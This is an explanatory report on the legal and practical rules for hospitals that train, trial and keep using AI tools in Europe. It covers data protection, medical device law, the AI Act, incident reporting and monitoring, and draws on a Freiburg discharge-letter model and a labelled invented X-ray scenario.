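The eye hospital in Freiburg, Germany, avoided sharing any records by training and running a language model on its own servers. *Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice* (Heilmeyer, Lyssenko and colleagues, 2026) studies this model, which suggests how to continue a sentence as a doctor writes the conclusion of a discharge letter. The team adapted an existing German model using about 80,000 anonymised letters.

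The study covered 27 junior doctors and 15,615 letters from January 2024 to February 2025. After a four-month baseline, the doctors could choose to switch the tool on. Eleven kept using it and 16 did not (the abstract gives 17, which does not fit the total). Senior doctors reviewed every letter, as usual.

| Average | Users before | Users after | Non-users before | Non-users after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
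| Words per minute | 39.5 | 46.7 | 41.8 | 44.4 |
| Review rounds per letter | 1.36 | 1.26 | 1.27 | 1.23 |

The users' writing speed rose more, and the difference was statistically significant, although its p-value appears as 0.045 in the text and 0.004 in a table. The difference in review rounds could be due to chance. The doctors also chose their own group, which is a larger problem. Thirteen of the non-users had tried the tool and given up, so the users were partly the people it suited.

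Data protection contributed to that weakness, because rules that protect staff from monitoring can make it harder to learn whether a tool helps them. Heilmeyer and colleagues explain that data protection and labour law prevented them from collecting details such as each doctor's typing speed and workload in advance. They used a voluntary survey afterwards instead, which could not fully show how the groups differed.

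An ethics board approved the study and the doctors consented. The paper attributes the project's GDPR compliance to its local servers, which is only partly convincing. Local servers remove the outside processor and any transfer abroad, but the hospital still needs a legal basis for using the letters, and possibly an impact assessment. Germany's Health Data Use Act, in force since March 2024, can help with the legal basis. It lets hospitals reuse their own treatment data for research and quality assurance, but restricts passing those data to others.

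If the 80,000 letters were truly anonymous, the GDPR applied to anonymising them but not to the training. Free text is difficult to anonymise because a letter without a name can still describe an unusual accident that a colleague or neighbour would recognise.

### When the trained model contains personal data

A model can also reveal its training data. In its December 2024 opinion on AI models, the EDPB said that storing numbers instead of records does not automatically make a model anonymous. A developer who calls a model anonymous must show that the chance of extracting training data from it, or of obtaining them through ordinary queries, is insignificant.

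This is a bigger concern for a language model trained on letters than for the intensive care model, which returns a single risk score. A language model might reproduce a rare phrase from a real patient's letter. A hospital that wants to share its model should test for this first, even if it doesn't intend to share the letters.

The opinion also covers unlawfully trained models. If the model still contains personal data, a hospital that buys it should check how the developer obtained that data. If the model is anonymous, the unlawful training does not by itself make later use unlawful, but the developer remains responsible for the training. In serious cases, an authority may order the developer to delete the dataset or even the model.

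### National routes to patient records

Because the research exception depends on national law, the same archive study can need a different permission in each country. The EDPB lists Danish, French and Italian provisions among those intended to provide the exception in Article 9(2)(j), but it has not examined whether they do.

| Country | Usual route without patients' consent | Role of the data protection authority |
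|---|---|---|
| France | The hospital declares that it follows a standard methodology | Writes the methodologies and authorises studies that depart from them |
| Denmark | Ethics committee approval also opens the records; otherwise the region decides | Involved only in particular cases |
| Norway | Researchers obtain an exemption from confidentiality | Does not grant the exemption |
| Italy | The research meets the conditions in section 110 of the data protection code | Sets safeguards and receives notice |

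France's data protection authority, the CNIL, has published several standard methodologies. One of them, MR-004, covers studies that reuse existing data. A hospital that meets every condition files a single declaration instead of seeking authorisation for each study. It must still inform patients, who can object. This is quick for an ordinary archive study, but an unusual AI project can fail one condition and need the full authorisation procedure.

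In Denmark, section 10 of the data protection act allows research on health data if the study is of significant importance to society. As a rule, nobody may later use those data for anything except research or statistics. A hospital that builds a model under this provision should therefore be careful about later moving the study's patient data into a care system.

Norway treats professional secrecy as a separate obstacle from data protection. The regional ethics committees can grant an exemption for research, while a health agency handles exemptions for developing clinical decision support. The second route suits hospitals that want to build a working tool rather than publish a scientific paper. An exemption lifts only the duty of secrecy, so the hospital still has to comply with the GDPR.

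Until a 2024 reform, Italy required researchers to consult its data protection authority, the Garante, before doing medical research without consent when they could not reach the patients. They now need a favourable ethics opinion and must follow the Garante's safeguards, which in some cases include publishing the impact assessment. Under Italy's 2025 law on AI, organisers of public and non-profit research on AI in healthcare can also notify the Garante and start after 30 days unless it blocks them.

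The Italian AI route comes closest to having an authority approve a project. It may suit AI better than the alternatives because the Garante sees every project and a hospital knows when it can begin. How well it works depends largely on whether the Garante has enough staff to read the notifications within a month.

### What may change

The EDPB's guidelines on research and anonymisation do not appear to be final yet. The consultation on the research guidelines closed on 25 June 2026, according to *Guidelines on data processing for scientific research*, a notice on Iceland's public services portal, island.is. The consultation on anonymisation ran until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). Separate guidelines on pseudonymisation were still in a consultation version in February, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes report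 on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation* (2026). Only the guidelines on legitimate interest are final, and they are the least useful to public hospitals.

Legislators may change the GDPR itself. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would add the regulation's first definition of scientific research. *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (Wyber, 2026) explains that the proposed wording includes work that supports innovation and allows commercial aims. The European Parliament's two lead negotiators have proposed opposing versions. One follows the OECD's approach to research and development, and the other limits research to autonomous work in the public interest.

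For hospitals, the most important amendments concern AI. Some would confirm that training and testing AI can be research, while others would exclude this work. Under an exclusion, a university hospital that trains a diagnostic model could lose the easier rules on reusing data, even if it publishes everything. Wyber, who writes for an organisation that represents researchers and libraries, opposes narrowing the definition. A very broad definition, however, would let companies claim research privileges for product development. It seems better to judge each project by its methods and openness, as the EDPB's six factors largely do, than by the technology it uses.

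The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They would keep the current definition of personal data and add a provision on pseudonymisation, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) criticises the position for opening personal data to AI training at the expense of privacy. Negotiations on the final text were still to come in late November, when Science Europe's *Position Statement Digital Omnibus* called for a definition of research based on how it is done, not on its expected uses.

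The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation in force since March 2025, will create another route. National health data access bodies will issue permits to use records from many hospitals inside secure computing environments. Permitted uses include training and testing algorithms for medical devices. Patients will be able to opt out. Most of these rules apply from March 2029. A project like the Dutch intensive care study could then apply for one permit instead of arranging access with each hospital. A hospital that studies only its own records will mostly continue to use the existing routes.

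### The five versions of the ultrasound tool

Version 1 needs the research exception and a national provision that supports it. The hospital should code the stored scans and complete an impact assessment if the archive is large. In Denmark, the ethics committee's approval would also give access to the records, while a Norwegian hospital would need an exemption from confidentiality.

Version 2 can use the same exception, but testing does not count as care just because the output is hidden. The hospital collects these scans while the patients are present, so it should tell them about the test and any outside recipient. If it plans to act on serious findings, it must keep the key that links each scan to a patient.

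Version 3 is used for both care and research, so the hospital should record a legal basis for each. The impact assessment should cover the risk that a wrong suggestion changes the diagnosis.

Version 4 uses trainees' scores, which are personal data but not health data, so Article 9 does not apply to them. A public hospital would probably rely on its public task of training staff as its legal basis. Consent is a weak basis because trainees depend on their supervisors. Any patient scans that the tool stores remain health data.

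The hospital relies on the care exception in Article 9(2)(h) for version 5 because the research has ended. It should update its impact assessment to cover daily use before the switch. If it wants to retrain the tool on new patients' scans, it needs to decide again whether the retraining is research, service improvement or product development.

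## What changes when the study ends and the tool stays in use

When a study ends, the approvals and exemptions that allowed a hospital to use an AI feedback tool without CE marking no longer apply, even if the software and the clinicians stay the same. The ethics committee approved a study protocol, the participants agreed to a study, and the research exceptions in data protection law and the AI Act required a research purpose, so none of these covers ordinary care. No authority has to withdraw anything, so a hospital can move from lawful research to unlawful use without being notified.

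The end of a study changes less for a CE-marked tool, like the one in the Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening. The hospital may go on using it within its intended purpose. But any safeguards the protocol included, such as a second reading of every scan, stop when the trial does.

### When a tool is "put into service"

Article 2(29) of the European Union's device regulation defines putting a device into service as first making it available to the final user as ready for use for its intended purpose. The definition excludes investigational devices, but a tool counts as one only while a clinical investigation is assessing it. Article 5(4) treats devices that a hospital makes and uses itself as put into service, so a hospital can't argue that its own software never reached the market.

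The AI Act's definition, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 3*, does not mention readiness, so calling a tool a "beta version" does not affect whether it meets the definition.

A hospital can meet both definitions while a trial is still running. For example, the protocol might cover daytime patients who have consented, while doctors on the night shift start using the same program for everyone else. Because those other patients aren't part of the study, the hospital has probably put the tool into service for them, and it needs a legal basis for doing so.

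### Four lawful ways to continue

The hospital can seek CE marking and becomes the manufacturer unless a company takes over the tool. After certification, the manufacturer must still collect and analyse data on the device throughout its lifetime. It must update a safety report at least every year for class IIb and III devices, and at least every two years for class IIa. It also needs someone with recognised regulatory expertise, and must keep the technical file for ten years after the last device goes on the market. Few hospitals are organised for this, so licensing the tool to a company is often more realistic. Certification takes time, and applying for it does not make it lawful to use the tool in the meantime.

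The in-house route in Article 5(5) is open to a hospital that meets all its conditions before routine use begins.

A further study is lawful if there is something left to find out. If the first trial measured accuracy, a second might test whether the tool changes treatment. The hospital needs new approvals and new consent, and the study covers only its own participants.

Finally, the hospital can switch the tool off. This is always lawful, but it can be difficult because clinicians who have used the tool for a year may have become slower or less confident without it. The protocol should therefore describe how staff will return to working without the tool.

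### Pilots that never formally end

A fifth option, to keep calling the work a pilot, is hard to defend under both regulations. The AI Act describes real-world testing as "temporary", and the MDR requires a systematic investigation. If nobody is analysing the results against a plan, the investigation has stopped, even if the hospital still calls the project a pilot.

Hospitals can have good reasons for a long pilot. Rare diseases take years to study, which supports a long study with a stated sample size and end date. An AI tool can get worse as patients and equipment change, which supports monitoring, though a hospital should do that in routine care anyway. Switching off a useful program may harm someone, which is a reason to arrange CE marking or the in-house route before the trial ends.

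An open-ended pilot also creates a gap in safety reporting. A sponsor reports adverse events during a clinical investigation, and a manufacturer reports incidents with devices on the market. A tool left running after a trial may be neither under investigation nor on the market. If it harms a patient, EU device law may not require anyone to report it, although national law might.

A simple remedy is to set the software to turn off on a fixed date unless a named manager has recorded the legal basis for routine use, so that a forgotten pilot ends automatically.

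### The hospital's duties as deployer

A hospital that keeps using a high-risk AI system takes on the deployer's duties once they apply, which for medical devices is in August 2028. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the hospital to follow the provider's instructions, provide human oversight, and ensure that input data under its control are relevant and sufficiently representative. The hospital must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it is risky, keep logs, inform staff, and cooperate with the authorities.

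The people who oversee the tool need authority as well as competence and training. A radiographer who notices strange results cannot oversee the tool effectively if nobody can stop it until a monthly meeting. The duty on input data matters when a hospital buys a new scanner, because the tool may perform worse on the new images.

The duty to inform patients under Article 26(11) applies only to Annex III systems. It therefore covers a program that ranks patients in an emergency department, but not a fracture detector that is high-risk only because it is a medical device, even though a missed fracture may matter more to the patient than a place in the queue. Helsedirektoratet, Norway's directorate of health, advises hospitals to plan clear information for patients in any case.

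### Which tools need a fundamental rights impact assessment

The European Commission's *Article 27* has the same boundary. It requires a fundamental rights impact assessment only for Annex III systems, except those in critical infrastructure. The requirement applies to public bodies and to private ones that provide public services. The European Commission's *Recital 96* includes healthcare among these services, so a private hospital can't assume it is exempt.

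| Hospital tool | Assessment under Article 27? |
|---|---|
| Fracture detector, high-risk only as a medical device | No |
| Emergency triage program, whether or not it is also a device | Yes |
| Software that assesses whether patients are entitled to a public health service | Yes |
| Skill score that counts towards a doctor's promotion | Yes |
| High-risk AI that protects the electricity supply | No, because of the infrastructure exception |
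| Documentation tool outside both high-risk categories | No |

In its assessment, the hospital describes how, how often and for how long it will use the system, who is likely to be affected and how the system could harm them. It also explains how people will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how to complain. It must update the assessment when circumstances change. In similar cases it may reuse an earlier assessment, including the provider's. Since the July 2026 amendments, the hospital may also refer to its data protection impact assessment or copy parts of it, according to the text in the Official Journal of the European Union.

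Diagnostic devices can do the most physical harm, but they are left out, presumably because a notified body has already examined their safety. However, a notified body doesn't know how a particular hospital will use the tool, or whether the hospital's patients include a group for whom the tool works badly. A hospital could cover both points in its data protection assessment, which it will usually need anyway.

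### Who must be told when something goes wrong

Device law places the main reporting duty on the manufacturer. Under Article 87 of the MDR, the manufacturer must report a serious incident to the competent authority within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death or an unanticipated serious deterioration in someone's health, and 2 days for a serious public health threat. An incident can be serious even if nobody was hurt, because the definition includes events that might have led to serious harm. A manufacturer that is unsure whether an incident is reportable must still report it.

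The MDR lets clinicians and patients report suspected serious incidents to the authority themselves, and national law can make this mandatory. The authority must then make sure the manufacturer knows. Manufacturers must also report any significant increase in the frequency of less serious errors.

The AI Act has its own reporting system, under which providers of high-risk AI normally report deaths, serious harm to health and certain other incidents to the market surveillance authority. For medical devices, however, *Article 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) limits these reports to infringements of EU law that protects fundamental rights. A missed tumour therefore leads to a report under the device rules. If investigators find that the program misses tumours mainly in women, that finding may also lead to an AI Act report about discrimination.

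The hospital has less time than the provider to report a serious incident. Article 26 requires it to tell the provider "immediately", then any importer or distributor and the authority. The European Commission published draft guidance on these reports, with a template, in September 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The draft interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). The provider's 15-day limit in Article 73 can run from the moment the hospital, as deployer, learns of the incident, so a delay by the hospital can leave the provider less time to report.

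The hospital may still have to notify the AI Act authority despite the narrower rule for devices. Article 73 limits the notification of serious incidents, but Article 26 separately requires the hospital to report a system that may present a risk, with no exception for devices. It is safest to report to both authorities. If one office does both jobs, a single report may be enough.

Under Article 33 of the GDPR, the hospital must report a data breach to the data protection authority unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The report is due within 72 hours of the hospital becoming aware of the breach, if feasible. If the risk is high, the hospital must normally tell the patients too. A vendor that processes data for the hospital must alert the hospital to a breach without undue delay. Sending a scan to the wrong hospital or accidentally overwriting a patient's record is a data breach,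 but a wrong diagnosis is not in itself one.

### The authorities in Denmark, Norway and the Netherlands

| Country | Device incidents | Data breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Danish Medicines Agency | Datatilsynet |
| Norway | Medical products agency (DMP) | Datatilsynet |
| Netherlands | Health and Youth Care Inspectorate (IGJ) | Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) |

The two authorities called Datatilsynet are separate bodies with the same name.

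The AI Act authorities are less settled. Denmark's act on AI names the Agency for Digital Government and Datatilsynet, but under the default in Article 74, the Danish Medicines Agency would supervise high-risk medical devices. In the Netherlands, the AP and the digital infrastructure inspectorate recommended in 2024 that existing supervisors keep the products they already oversee, which would leave AI in medical devices with the IGJ. That recommendation did not designate an authority, so a Dutch hospital should check the current law.

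The AI Act does not bind Norwegian hospitals until Norway takes it into national law, which it had not done when Helsedirektoratet described the rules in 2024. The government has since chosen the communications authority, Nkom, to coordinate supervision. Article 73 lets each country choose which authority receives reports about devices, so this may not be Nkom. A hospital should name the chosen authority in its incident procedure before an incident occurs.

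### An invented error after an update

Suppose it is March 2029 and the present rules still apply. A hospital in an EU country uses a CE-marked program that marks suspected collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. The company installs an update on Monday. On Wednesday the program and the doctor both miss a small collapse, and the patient goes home. He returns the next day and needs an emergency chest drain. A radiologist checks other images and finds that the program now misses small collapses on X-rays from one mobile machine.

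| Who acts | What they do | Whom they tell | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Suspends the program and reports the incident and the continuing risk | The company first, then the AI Act authority | Immediately |
| Radiologist or hospital | Reports a suspected serious incident | Device authority | Set by national law, if compulsory |
| Company | Reports the patient's unexpected deterioration | Device authority | 10 days after learning of it |
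| Company | Withdraws the update and warns other users | Device authority and other hospitals | Authority told before the withdrawal, unless it is urgent |
| Company | Reports under Article 73 | Authority chosen for AI incidents in devices | Only if the error also infringes fundamental rights |
| Hospital | Reports a data breach | Data protection authority | Not required here |

The hospital should save the X-ray, the logs and the version number before anyone restores the old software, because a well-meant repair could destroy the evidence. The company must tell the authorities before it alters the device in a way that could affect the investigation.

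If a hospital causes an error by raising the threshold at which the program marks an image, it might itself have to investigate and report the incident as the manufacturer. Helsedirektoratet warns that an organisation takes on the manufacturer's legal duties if it modifies a device in a way that may affect compliance.

If the hospital had built the program under the in-house exemption, no company would be there to report problems. The MDR defines an "incident" as a problem with a device made available on the market, which an in-house device is not. The hospital must still review its experience with the program and correct the fault, but only national law can oblige it to tell the device authority. It should report voluntarily even where the law doesn't require it, since another hospital may have built its own tool on the same model.

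### How hospitals monitor AI after introduction

There is little direct evidence on how European hospitals check AI tools locally, but American figures give some idea of the problem. In the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey, 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own data, and 44% had checked for bias. A large minority had apparently relied on evidence from elsewhere. Many of the models were ordinary risk scores, though, and it is unclear how many hospitals repeated the checks later.

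Monitoring can work if somebody has the power to act on it. The University of Michigan's hospital switched off a sepsis alert in April 2020, after the pandemic changed its mix of patients and the program began to raise false alarms. The hospital already had a committee that governed clinical AI and could make that decision.

Staff easily notice false alarms because they are annoying, but they may welcome a drop in the number of alerts. Hospitals could check the logs for such a drop. If a tool normally marks 12 in every 100 X-rays and marks 5 after an update, something has probably changed, and staff can see this before they know any final diagnoses. They should compare the rates for each machine separately, because an average across the hospital could hide the fault in the invented example.

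Reviewing disagreements between the software and the clinicians is more informative but takes more work. Specialists did this in the LungIMPACT trial, but few departments could do it routinely. It also misses mistakes that the tool and the doctor both make, as in the example. A hospital therefore needs to compare at least a sample of results with what happened to the patients later.

Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must run their own monitoring. The European Commission is due to publish guidance and a template for these monitoring plans by 2 September 2027. A provider can see errors across many hospitals, but it often doesn't learn the final diagnosis unless the hospitals share it.

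### Norway's advice on readiness

Helsedirektoratet advises hospitals to assess themselves as well as the product. It says managers should work out how the tool will change people's tasks and workload, who needs training, and whether the hospital needs new roles. They should also budget for running the old and new systems side by side and plan for periods when the AI is unavailable. The directorate also suggests considering ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation.

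The advice on staff is that clinicians should take part in choosing the tool, understand its limits and maintain their own skills over time. Hospitals may need routines to counter automation bias, the tendency to trust a program's answer too readily. For example, doctors might record their own reading of some scans before they see the software's.

The directorate supports its point about local conditions with a study of AI for diabetic eye disease. Google's researchers followed the system in clinics in Thailand. It rejected about a fifth of the photographs as too poor to grade, partly because nurses often had to take them in badly lit rooms, a problem that laboratory tests of its accuracy had not revealed.

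The Norwegian advice is sensible, but it does not say how far performance may fall before a hospital should stop using a tool, and a general guide probably couldn't. The hospital should set that threshold before introducing the tool, when nobody yet has a reason to defend it. A team that has just finished a trial should still do the assessment, even if its staff already know the software, because trials often have extra staff, selected patients and researchers who answer questions, which routine care does not have.

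### Version 5 of the ultrasound tool

Version 5 of the diagnostic tool is still in service after the trial but has no CE marking. The hospital should switch it off now unless it has already met the conditions for in-house devices.

If the hospital does meet those conditions, its duties to outside bodies are light. On the Medical Device Coordination Group's reading, an in-house device is not high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, so Articles 26 and 27 would not apply unless the hospital also used the tool for something in Annex III, such as emergency triage. The MDR's incident-reporting rules would not apply either. The hospital must still review experience with the device, correct faults, and comply with data protection law, AI literacy requirements and any additional national rules.

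The hospital would do well to follow Article 26 anyway, because no notified body has checked the tool and no other hospital will notice its errors. It should keep the logs, agree with the device authority on how to report a missed diagnosis, and name a clinician who can switch the tool off without asking permission. Before each update, it should test the new version on a fixed set of old scans, including some from every ultrasound machine that staff use with the tool.
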